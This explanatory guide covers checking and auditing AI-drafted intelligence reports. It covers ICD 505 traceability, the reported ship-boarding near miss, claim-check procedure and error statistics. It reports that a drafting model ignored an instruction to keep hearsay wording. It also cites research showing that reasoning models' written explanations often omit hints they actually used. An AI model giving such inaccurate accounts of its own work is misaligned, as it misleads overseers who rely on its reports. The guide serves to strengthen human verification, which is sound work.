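| User and time | Analyst 14, 7 May 2026, 09:12 |
| Model and version | In-house drafting model, version 3.2 |
| Approved use | Summaries of raw reporting, under the model owner's approval of 11 March |
| Prompt | Has the brigade received orders to move? Cite a passage for each statement |
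| Standing instructions | Answer only from the passages supplied, and keep any wording about how a source knows something |
| Settings | Ten passages, temperature 0, collection as of 7 May at 06:00 |
| Passages retrieved | Identifiers and full text of all ten, in rank order. HR-0417, page 3, ranked second |
| Output | "The brigade has orders to move", citing HR-0417, page 3 |
| Human changes | At 09:40 the analyst read pages 1 and 3, replaced "has orders" with "is to prepare", and added that the account was second-hand |
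| Not checked | The original-language notes of the meeting |

Temperature controls how randomly the system picks each word fragment. At a temperature of 0, the system normally picks the most probable fragment, but the same query can still produce different text because of how the computers carry out the calculation. The settings alone don't guarantee that anyone can reproduce the output, so the record has to include the output itself.

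The minister needs only the sentence. A cleared reader who doubts it can open HR-0417. A reviewer can open M-2291 and see that the model didn't follow an instruction to keep the hearsay. The model owner will want to know about that even though the analyst caught it. Anyone who asks why the draft didn't mention the railway official's report on the annual exercise can check the ten passages the model received and see that the report wasn't among them.

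The machine record needs its own classification and access limits. It includes the questions an agency has asked, which show what the agency doesn't know and would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

### Traceability under ICD 505

ODNI's ICD 505 requires agencies to keep data traceable "to the maximum extent practicable" and to build systems that let staff meet ICD 206 where it is relevant. The directive also requires agencies to track where each AI system came from and how it has changed throughout its life, but an agency could do this perfectly and still not know where a particular sentence came from.

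How precisely a statement can be traced depends on where the system got the information. With retrieval, the software can log every passage it copies into the model's input, as in the example. Information from training or tuning can't be traced this way, because the model doesn't keep what it learned from as separate records. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that the legal framework for US intelligence still assumes units of information that people can tag, search and delete. An agency can list the reports it used to tune a model, but it generally can't tell which of them led to a given sentence. If the model states a fact that isn't in any retrieved passage, the analyst should find a document that supports it or remove it.

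The phrase also gives whoever buys the system a good deal of discretion. If an agency chooses a product that doesn't log its passages, it can argue afterwards that tracing them wasn't practicable. That argument would be much harder to make if the purchase contract had required the log.

### Telling the recipient

ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients of IC data when IC AI has produced or "substantially influenced" that data, for instance with a watermark. Recipients include policymakers and analysts at other agencies. The directive makes exceptions where operational needs, the protection of sources and methods, or security considerations prevent notification.

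There are fair reasons for the exceptions. A notice that a machine translated an obscure dialect could reveal that the agency can process it in bulk. But ICD 505 doesn't name an approver for exceptions or require a record of them, so when a report has no notice, the recipient can't tell whether the agency omitted it or didn't use AI. The agency could at least put its reason for omitting a notice in the machine record, where a cleared reviewer would find it.

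The duty doesn't cover text that an analyst took from an ordinary chatbot, because free public AI is exempt, although ICS 206-01 may still require a citation. The duty also doesn't seem to cover a British assessment drafted with British software, because that isn't the product of IC AI.

ODNI doesn't define "substantially", and counting machine-written words is a misleading way to measure it. Suppose one analyst reaches her judgement alone and has a model turn her notes into four pages of prose. Another writes every word herself, but reads only the 25 messages that a program picked out of 10,000. The program influenced the second report more than the model influenced the first, because a poor selection could have reversed the second report's conclusion. A notice that covered only drafting would not disclose the program's role.

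A better test is whether a mistake by the machine could have changed a judgement without a person noticing. Spelling correction would rarely meet this test. Selection and translation often would, and so would a summary, unless the analyst had checked the originals. Borderline cases are still a matter of opinion, so the agency should write down examples.

USGS, the US government's earth-science agency, has a rule that is easier to apply. Authors must disclose most uses of AI tools, including large language models, and give the tools' names and versions. The rule exempts machine-learning models built for specific scientific tasks if authors follow the agency's data-management practices, which include describing their techniques in the publication or data record. The exemption works when readers see the methods section, but a similar one in intelligence could leave a policymaker unaware that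 an image detector had supplied a report's central fact.

Even a clear rule fails if someone earlier in the chain doesn't apply it. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, notes that analysts may not know when or how AI produced the findings they rely on. If the translated transcript arrives without a notice, the analyst can't pass one on and may sincerely tell the minister that no AI was involved. The notice therefore has to be part of the data and stay attached when the text is copied into other documents.

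### Whether labels make readers more careful

Experiments so far suggest that a label alone may do little. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some participants saw a label saying an AI had written the text, some saw one saying a human expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly all of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the arguments moved their opinions or how accurate they judged the text to be.

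However, labels that disclose AI use can lower people's opinion of the author. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than those who did not. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed their AI use. An analyst who expects her editor to think less of her for using AI therefore has a motive not to disclose it, especially if she thinks nobody will find out.

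Neither study involved intelligence officers, who are trained to judge sources, or measured whether readers opened a citation. The studies do suggest that putting "AI-assisted" at the top of a page is much less useful than telling the reader what to check. A note such as "A machine translated the intercept in paragraph 3, and no linguist has heard the recording" is more useful because the minister's staff can then ask for a linguist.

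### How much of the process to record

Some people want reports to go much further, separating the machine's contributions from the analyst's and describing the prompts. The best argument for this is that a model can affect an analyst's thinking before she writes anything. If she asks it for possible explanations of the brigade's activity and it offers four, she may never consider a fifth. The finished report may contain none of the model's words, so only the prompt and answer would show where those explanations came from.

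Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* proposes strict rules for official Air Force documents. Each document would open with a prominent disclosure and a certification that the generated information is accurate, and every generated passage would have its own citation. This works for a paragraph pasted in whole, but less well when the model drafts a sentence, the analyst changes half of it, and the model then shortens the result.

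McMahon, a US government analyst who wrote his paper during a fellowship at Harvard, also expects machine suggestions and human thought to become harder to separate. His proposed amendment to ICD 203 would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgement and to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He deliberately limits this requirement to assessments and judgements, excluding the large volume of data that machines may have processed beforehand. The limit keeps the duty manageable, but it leaves out the selection of evidence, where an unnoticed error can do the most harm.

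An analyst who runs 30 queries in a day and spends three minutes logging each one by hand loses an hour and a half. Software can save the prompts, passages and successive drafts automatically, without having to decide who wrote each sentence. Reading the logs is the larger burden. Thirty queries with ten passages each add 300 passages a day, and no reviewer will read them all. A reviewer can instead start from a sentence that matters and open only the record behind it.

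If managers use full logs to judge how clever an analyst's questions are, she will try out half-formed ideas somewhere unrecorded, possibly on a public chatbot. Better software won't solve this problem, so access to the logs should be limited to reviewing reports, investigating errors and auditing misuse. The reader of a report needs a sentence or two about the machine steps a judgement depends on.

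### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Keeping logs takes more work than asking the model how it reached a statement, but the model's explanation can be unreliable even though it often sounds convincing. The model predicts its explanation like any other text, without looking up a record of the earlier calculation, so it may name reports that played no part in the answer.

McMahon cites a principle from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that generated the output. Models can fall well short of this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model had evidently used the hint, its written reasoning mentioned it in only some cases, on average 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and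 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models' explanations may be more accurate, but the analyst still can't tell from the wording whether a particular one is. She can use it as a lead, for example by opening the reports it names.

A log that the surrounding software writes is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model's description of itself. It shows which passages the model received, but not which of them produced the sentence. To investigate that, an engineer can remove a passage and rerun the query several times. If "has orders to move" disappears whenever HR-0417 is missing, that report probably led to the claim. If the claim persists, it may have come from another passage or from the training data. Even when the test identifies the right passage, someone has to compare it with the sentence.

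## Checking a machine-written draft before release

It seems that nobody made that comparison for one American intelligence report in spring 2026 until military aircraft were already in the air. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to write the report and concluded that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials took a closer look at the evidence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

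### How the false report reached commanders

The analyst started with intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Ynetnews, which retells CNN's story, the analyst entered this into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

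The formatting may have done as much damage as the misidentification. Commanders can't recheck every report they receive, so they take a familiar layout as a sign that the usual people have done the usual checks. Software can now produce that layout even when no one has done those checks.

Someone could have caught the error at each step:

| What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest | A list of approved uses that left out identifying cargo |
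| The analyst accepted the answer | Opening the manifest and the intercepts, and asking a specialist in nuclear equipment |
| AI put the finding into the standard format | A source descriptor stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| The report went out | A check by a second person before release |
| Forces prepared to board | A request for independent evidence before aircraft took off |

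Opening the sources might not have been enough without the specialist, because many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. An analyst who doesn't know the equipment could read the same manifest and agree with the chatbot. Someone may also have carried out one of these checks and missed the error. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through.

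The account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, and the many retellings add no independent confirmation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. That distinction may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

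Some retellings have introduced errors of their own. TechRadar's headline turns weapons-programme components into "nuclear arms on board". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the chatbot made up its conclusion, but the misidentification could equally have been a bad inference from a real manifest entry. A reviewer would catch an invented entry on opening the source but would need expertise to spot a bad inference.

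### The official response

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. An official told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". This is a general policy, and the statement does not show whether anyone followed it for this report.

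By 22 September, three senior Democratic senators had demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Defense Secretary Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access. It is not publicly clear whether either has replied. The senators' letter says Special Operations Command Pacific disseminated the false intelligence, but retellings of CNN's story say only that the material about the manifest originated there. Outsiders therefore can't tell which command released the report, or whose releasing official should answer for it.

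CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, and that no single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in an operation. ICD 203 sets analytic standards, but it is unclear whether the intelligence directives covered this analyst, because Special Operations Command is a combatant command. The Pentagon may be slow to adopt a common rule. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The group that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

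### The claim check, step by step

A claim check tests each factual statement in a draft against the source cited for it. It is the main part of a longer procedure that an analyst can follow with any machine-written draft. Someone who did not write the draft should then repeat at least the most important parts of the procedure.

1. **Split the draft into claims.** A claim is a statement that can be true or false on its own. "Two battalions left by rail on 4 May" contains at least three, because the number, the transport and the date could each be wrong. Judgements go on a separate list, since no single source can confirm them.
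2. **Open each source.** The analyst needs the original document, including the source note and the paragraphs around the cited one. If she isn't cleared to read it, she marks the claim as unchecked and asks someone who is.
3. **Test the support.** The source may support the claim, support part of it, contradict it or not address it. It helps to write down what the passage establishes before rereading the claim, because a reader who has the claim in mind tends to find it in the passage.
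4. **Search for what the draft left out.** She runs a search for the opposite conclusion and looks at the documents that ranked just too low for the model to receive.
5. **Compare probability words and caveats with the originals.** If a source wrote that the brigade "may" move and the draft has "likely", the model has supplied a probability of 55 to 80% that nobody estimated. Foreign scales differ too. British assessments use "realistic possibility" for roughly 40 to 50%, and a summary that shortens this to "possible" loses the number.
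6. **Test rival explanations.** For each key judgement, she lists other explanations and asks which pieces of evidence would look different if one of them were true. Evidence that fits all of them equally well can't help her choose.
7. **Sign.** The signature covers one version of the text, and lists which claims she checked and which she didn't.

If the draft changes after it is signed, someone has to check the changed sentences again. This applies even when a program only reformats the draft, because a model asked to tidy the layout can also change a word. Ordinary comparison software will show every difference between the two versions in seconds.

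People are most likely to skip searching for omissions and testing rival explanations, because nothing in the draft prompts them to do either. But only these steps can reveal that a draft is wrong when its citations are all correct.

### A worked example

Here is an invented paragraph that a model might write about the missile brigade:

> An army officer reports that the air-defence brigade is to prepare to move (HR-0417). A satellite image of 5 May shows 22 railway wagons at its garrison, and crews began loading launchers that evening (IM-208). Two sources report that the brigade will reach the port by 16 May (HR-0417, HR-0425). It is likely to deploy there within two weeks.

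It reads well, and every citation leads to a real document. The analyst splits the three factual sentences into four claims and opens the sources:

| Claim | What the source contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An officer reports that the brigade is to prepare to move | The officer heard this from a colleague and has seen no written order | Dropped caveat |
| There were 22 wagons at the garrison on 5 May | An image analyst counted 22 | Supported |
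| Crews began loading launchers that evening | One image, taken at 10:40 in the morning, with no loading visible | Invented fact |
| Two sources report that the brigade will reach the port by 16 May | HR-0417 gives no date or destination. In HR-0425, a dock worker reports a berth reserved from 16 May for unspecified military cargo | Merged sources |

The claim merged from two sources is probably the hardest of these errors to spot. The model took the brigade from one report and the port and date from another, producing a statement found in neither. A reviewer who opened only HR-0425 would find the port and date and might approve the claim.

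The invented claim about loading is easy to miss for a different reason. It shares a sentence and a citation with the 22 wagons, which are in the image, so someone checking sentence by sentence could confirm the wagons and not check the loading.

Her search for omissions then turns up the railway official's report on the annual exercise. She rewrites the paragraph:

> An army officer reports a colleague's remark that the air-defence brigade is to prepare to move. He has seen no written order. A satellite image of 5 May shows 22 railway wagons at the brigade's garrison. A dock worker reports that the port has reserved a berth from 16 May for military cargo he did not identify. A railway official reports that the army has booked the wagons in both directions, as it does for its annual exercise. The brigade is likely to move within two weeks, but the evidence does not show whether the move would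 be for the exercise or a longer deployment.

The word "likely" is still in the draft, but it now applies to a move that may be routine. The defence minister would read the revised version quite differently from the first, although the analyst has removed only one outright invention.

### How often AI answers go beyond their sources

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these kinds of errors. None used classified reporting, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so an agency can't assume that its own system has the same error rates.

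*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), by Kevin Wu and colleagues, comes closest to a claim check. They asked seven models 800 medical questions, split the answers into statements, and checked whether the cited source supported the statement in about 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained something the cited sources did not support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

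Judging by those last two figures, the errors probably clustered in particular answers. If each answer had five statements and the errors fell at random, a 30% error rate would leave 83% of answers with at least one unsupported statement, but the actual share was much lower. A reviewer who finds one unsupported claim in a paragraph should therefore check the rest of that paragraph before moving on.

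An unsupported statement may be true, since the model may have learned the fact in training, but it fails the check until someone finds a document that supports it.

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, have similar problems. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited AI search engines and these agents. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, ranged from 40 to 80% across the systems. Answers to debated questions were often one-sided, so more searching and more citations evidently don't guarantee a balanced draft.

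Stronger models still hallucinated in a later test. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard* from 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and code, and continued each into a longer conversation. The best setup they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. The questions were deliberately hard, so this is not an estimate for everyday use, though questions about obscure military units are also hard.

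In the largest manual check, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rate about 3,000 answers to news questions. The answers came from consumer versions of AI assistants from mid-2025. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%. In an earlier BBC test that year, 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

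Machine-written summaries can drop the caveats in their sources. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 machine summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the original, such as a result about the patients in one trial presented as a result about patients in general. Several leading models overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, and the odds of overgeneralizing were nearly five times as high in machine summaries as in human ones. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. Reviewers therefore still need to compare a draft's caveats with those in its sources, even if the model was told to "keep all caveats".

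These percentages have different denominators, and rates per statement, per citation and per answer can differ widely for the same system. What counts as "significant" also depends on who is judging. An agency needs figures from a planned sample of its own material.

### Testing models against the analytic standards

Public tests of models against ICD 203 itself are much rarer. McMahon drew up criteria for an experiment on two of the nine tradecraft standards, separating evidence from judgement and considering alternatives. He chose them partly because a simple AI tool and a sample set of documents would be enough to test them.

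One criterion is that the tool can report facts without characterising them. In his example, a surveillance team records that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way along a one-way street and then pulled over. If the tool summarises this as "drove evasively", it has added a motive. He would allow the tool to suggest counter-surveillance in a separate statement, citing a source on what counter-surveillance looks like, so that the analyst can decide whether it applies. Other criteria require the tool to update its assumptions when new evidence arrives, such as a report establishing that somebody else was driving.

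He would require the tool to explain why each alternative is weaker than the main judgement. A token paragraph on "other possibilities" would not easily meet that requirement. But he also requires each alternative to be plausible, and specialists can disagree about that, so a fair test would need several graders who don't know which drafts came from a machine. It would also need human drafts for comparison. Without them, the graders couldn't tell whether a model that met the standard in 70% of cases was better or worse than the analysts it was helping.

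The US Air Force's 55th Wing, which flies reconnaissance aircraft, has asked how to verify that a model complies with ICD 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* sets out the question and notes that identical inputs can produce different outputs. One successful draft therefore proves little, and testers have to run each task several times. Neither the wing nor McMahon seems to have published results, so a vendor's claim that its product "complies with ICD 203" has no public test behind it yet.

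### A second model as checker

Having another model do the claim check saves time. The software gives the model one claim and the cited passage, and prompts it to check whether the passage supports the claim. A good setup withholds the rest of the draft, since a persuasive argument could bias the model's answer. It also makes the model quote the words it relied on, so that ordinary software can confirm they are in the passage. Quotations, dates and report numbers don't need a model, because a simple text search will find most mismatches.

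Model checkers can be fairly good at this narrow task. In a 2024 preprint of the medical study, Wu and colleagues reported that GPT-4's verdicts on sources agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That is useful for deciding where people should look first, but about one verdict in eight differed from the doctors'.

Suppose a draft has 60 claims and ten are wrong. A checker flags eight of the ten, along with five of the 50 correct claims. The analyst then reads 13 claims instead of 60. Two wrong claims remain among the 47 that the checker passed, which she now has less reason to read.

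A second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Ten such drafts would contain 100 wrong claims, and the first checker would miss 20 of them. If the second checker also missed a fifth of the wrong claims, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, four would get through. If it missed exactly the same claims as the first, all 20 would get through.

Real models are somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Buying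 the checker from another vendor is still sensible, but it helps less than one might expect.

In the case of the Chinese ship, if the chatbot confused an ordinary industrial part with a nuclear component because the two often appear together in public writing, a second model trained on the same writing could well make the same mistake. A checker given only the claim and the cited passage also can't detect a missing document or a false source.

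An agency can still use models to check drafts if it looks into whatever they flag and doesn't accept a pass in place of a person's approval. Before relying on a model, the agency should test it on known errors from its own files, particularly dropped caveats and merged sources. The record should also state which claims a person checked and which only a program checked.

### What a full check costs

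Checking sixty claims at three minutes each takes three hours. Three minutes is realistic only if the citation opens at the right page and the analyst is cleared to read it. If she has to find the document herself, the earlier estimate of five minutes is more realistic. The search for omissions and the work on rival explanations take additional time.

Checking a machine-written draft offsets some of the time saved by not writing it by hand. If the model saves four hours of writing and the check takes three, the agency saves one hour. An agency that reports a saving of four hours is either leaving out the time spent checking or not checking the draft.

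Checking a draft is worthwhile even if errors are rare. If only 1% of claims were wrong, and the errors were independent, a draft of 60 claims would have a 45% chance of containing at least one error. At 5%, the chance would be 95%. Most of these errors would be harmless, but someone has to check the draft to know which ones are.

Two people can divide the claims and finish in an hour and a half, as long as one of them then reads the whole draft. Shortening the draft saves more time. A page with 20 claims takes an hour to check, and the minister may well prefer it. Extra sentences are easy to generate with a model, but each one adds to the reviewer's work, so the analyst should cut the draft before checking it.

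### Smart risks and the depth of review

CIA Director John Ratcliffe has argued for accepting some errors in return for speed. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," he said in remarks quoted in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He is right that no approach is risk-free. People also make mistakes in reports, and even a well-checked warning is useless if it arrives after the attack. But he was talking about adopting technology in general and did not propose releasing unchecked reports.

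In their letter, the senators go to the other extreme and ask for tradecraft standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No amount of review can guarantee that, and an agency that seriously tried would publish very little.

The disagreement is mostly about what happens after a mistake. Ratcliffe's promise to "course correct" works when a correction can undo the harm. The agency can fix the wrong year for a missile test in a background note with little lost, but it can't undo the boarding of a Chinese ship by troops sent because of a chatbot's error.

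As a rough calculation, suppose a full check reveals a decision-changing mistake in one report out of 20. A three-hour delay for the check is then worthwhile if acting on such a mistake would do more than 20 times as much harm as the delay. In the ship's case, acting on a mistake could have led to an armed clash with China. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers 45 nautical miles in three hours, which would rarely put it out of reach unless it was about to enter a port or another country's waters. Based on what is publicly known, the case for waiting was very strong.

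Speed also affects the people doing the checking. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute reports quickly. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quotes a Chinese academic, Shen Yi, who made a similar point about speed taking precedence over verification. The newspaper that published it is run by the Communist Party and has its own reasons to publicise the case, but the point is sound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, retired general Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's early AI work, saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Requiring more review achieves little if nobody is available to carry it out, and Shanahan also said that targeting had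 withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

It makes sense, then, to spend reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm:

| Likely use | Check before release | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Background reading within the team | Software checks dates, numbers and quotations. The analyst checks a few claims and marks the rest as unchecked | Analyst |
| Routine report for policymakers | Every claim behind a key judgement, and a search for omissions | Analyst and reviewer |
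| Report that could lead to force, arrests or sanctions | Every claim, by someone who did not draft it. A specialist confirms technical identifications, and an officer counts the independent origins | Analyst, reviewer and releasing official |
| Urgent warning | The few claims that the warning depends on. The full check continues after release | Releasing official, with a list of what nobody has checked |

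Reports that people write unaided should be reviewed just as thoroughly. If a machine-assisted draft needed three hours of review and a human one needed none, analysts would have a good reason to hide their use of AI. A human-written report about nuclear components on a Chinese ship would also have deserved a full check.

Nobody can be sure how a report will be used. A note written as background can reach a planner who is looking for targets. The level of checking should therefore appear at the top of the report and stay with the text when someone copies it. An officer who wants to use a background note to justify a boarding would then see that nobody had checked it for that purpose, and would have to ask for the full check first.

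For an urgent warning, the releasing official can telephone the people most likely to act on it and tell them which claims are not yet verified. Those people can put forces on alert, which is easy to reverse, while the analyst checks the remaining claims.

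## Measuring how often the system is wrong

A claim check finds the mistakes in one draft. The model owner has to decide whether the agency should use the system for this kind of work at all, so he needs to know how often it errs across hundreds of drafts. He can estimate this with an error audit, a planned check of a sample of outputs. The arithmetic is fairly simple. Agreeing on what counts as an error is harder, and in intelligence it is sometimes impossible to find out what was true.

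### What counts as an error

The owner should define an error before anyone sees the sample, because people tend to excuse the mistakes of a system they like. For a drafting system, the obvious definition is a claim that its cited source doesn't support. Some errors do far more harm than others, so the judges also need grades of severity:

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No reader would judge or act differently | The draft has 21 railway wagons and the image shows 22 |
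| Serious | A reader would trust a judgement too much or too little | The draft omits that the informant was repeating a colleague |
| Critical | The error could change a key judgement or an action | "Is to prepare to move" becomes "has orders to move" |

An agency might accept minor errors in 5% of claims but stop using a system that makes one critical error in a thousand. A single error rate that combines the two doesn't help with either decision.

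The owner also has to choose whether to measure errors per claim, per report or, for an image system, per detection. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a report with 40 claims has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^40). A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 98% accurate even though more than half of its reports contain an error. In practice errors tend to cluster, so fewer reports would be faulty, but those reports would contain more errors on average.

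Counting claims doesn't catch omissions, which need a retrieval test like the curator's.

The owner has to decide which text to sample. The model's original output shows how often the model errs, and the released report shows how many errors remain after review. If the error rates are 2% and 0.5%, the reviewers are removing three-quarters of the errors. An agency that saves only the final text can't calculate that share.

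### Drawing the sample

The software should list every claim the system wrote in the period, including those in drafts that analysts threw away, since those drafts were probably the worst. A random-number generator should then pick which claims to check. User complaints are no substitute for this sample, because users report only the errors they notice.

Checking one claim from each of 300 reports gives a more precise estimate of the error rate than checking 20 claims from each of 15 reports, although the judges have to open more files. Claims in the same report often share a source and a prompt, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims from each report and ρ measures how closely errors within a report are correlated, with 0 meaning not at all. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is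 2.9, and the 300 claims from 15 reports are only as informative as about 103 independent ones.

Auditors should sample high-consequence work more heavily, because a plain random sample may contain hardly any of it. Suppose the system wrote 10,000 claims last quarter, 1,000 of them in reports that could lead to the use of force. The auditors check 150 claims from those reports and 150 from the rest. They find six errors in the first group (4%) and two in the second (1.3%). Combining the groups gives 8 errors in 300 claims, or 2.7%, which overstates the system's overall error rate because half the sample came from the tenth of the work with the higher error rate. Weighting each group's rate by its share of the work gives 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 1.3%, or about 1.6%. The owner should publish the 4% as well, because commanders need to know the error rate for reports that could lead to the use of force.

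The precision of an estimated error rate depends much more on how many claims are sampled than on what fraction of the output they make up. A random sample of 300 claims gives about as precise an estimate for five million claims as for 5,000, so auditing a busy system takes little more work than auditing a quiet one.

### Two judges and a score for their agreement

As with image labels, two people judge each sampled claim separately and a third settles their disagreements. The two judges shouldn't know which version of the model wrote the claim. The third person should record the reasons for each decision so that auditors can define an error more precisely in the next audit.

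Suppose two judges check a simple random sample of 300 claims. The first marks nine as wrong and the second marks seven, but only four claims are on both lists. They both pass the same 288 claims, so they agree on 292 out of 300, or 97%. But two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance, in this case about 95% of the time.

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more the judges agreed than they would have by chance. Here it is (97.33 − 94.81) ÷ (100 − 94.81), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judges agreed on 4 of the 12 claims that at least one of them marked as wrong. With a score this low, the owner should suspect that his definition is vague and have the judges discuss a few practice cases before they start again.

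Suppose the third person upholds the four shared findings and one more from each judge, for a total of six errors. Each judge found five of the six, so together they probably missed few, provided they tend to miss different errors. That assumption is doubtful, so mixing known errors into the sample is a better test of the judges.

Even perfect agreement between the judges (a kappa of 1) wouldn't show that they were right. Both may misread a source in the same way, and both will pass a claim that accurately repeats a false report.

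### What six errors in 300 can support

Six errors in 300 claims is an error rate of 2%. Another random sample of 300 might have contained three errors or ten, so the owner should also report the 95% interval, which runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true rate in about 95 audits out of 100.

These limits come from Wilson's formula, in which p is the error rate in the sample, n is the number of claims and z is 1.96:

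> [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when errors are rare. If the judges find no errors, it gives an interval from zero to zero, as though the system were perfect. But if they find no errors in 300 claims, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would make no errors in 300 claims about 5% of the time. When the judges find no errors, dividing three by the number of claims gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the true rate.

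By the same shortcut, the judges would have to check about 3,000 claims and find no critical errors to show that such errors occur in fewer than one claim in 1,000. At five minutes a claim, two judges would spend a total of 500 hours on this. For more typical error rates, the number of claims needed is roughly 3.84 × p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the expected error rate and d is the acceptable margin on either side. Estimating a rate near 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 claims, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

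An interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It doesn't cover work that the auditors didn't sample from, such as reports in another language. In its guide AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from broader measures of performance. It warns that common ways of reporting results can confuse the two and misstate the uncertainty. Results on public tests can also vary too widely for an agency to base a decision on them. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions.

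### Why most alarms can be false

Auditing a detector raises a problem that catches out even careful people. Suppose an image detector examines 10,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 100, or 1%, are missile launchers. Its sensitivity, another name for recall, is 90%, so it flags 90 of the launchers. Its specificity, the share of other objects that it correctly leaves alone, is 95%:

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
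|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are correct, a precision of about 15%. The detector wrongly flags just 5% of the objects that aren't launchers, but there are 99 of those for every launcher. Its overall accuracy is 95%, yet a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Accuracy alone is therefore almost useless for judging a detector of rare targets.

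Precision also depends on how common launchers are among the objects the detector scans. If the agency points the same detector at a garrison where 20% of the objects are launchers, about 82% of its flags will be right. A certificate that lists "82% precision" would be accurate for the garrison but badly misleading for a search of the whole border.

A second source of evidence helps a good deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If a radar system with the same two rates examined the 585 flagged objects, it would confirm about 81 launchers and 25 other objects, raising precision to about 77%. It would also reject nine launchers that the first system had found, bringing the total missed to 19. If the second system analyzes the same photograph, both may misclassify a good decoy, and the gain will be much smaller.

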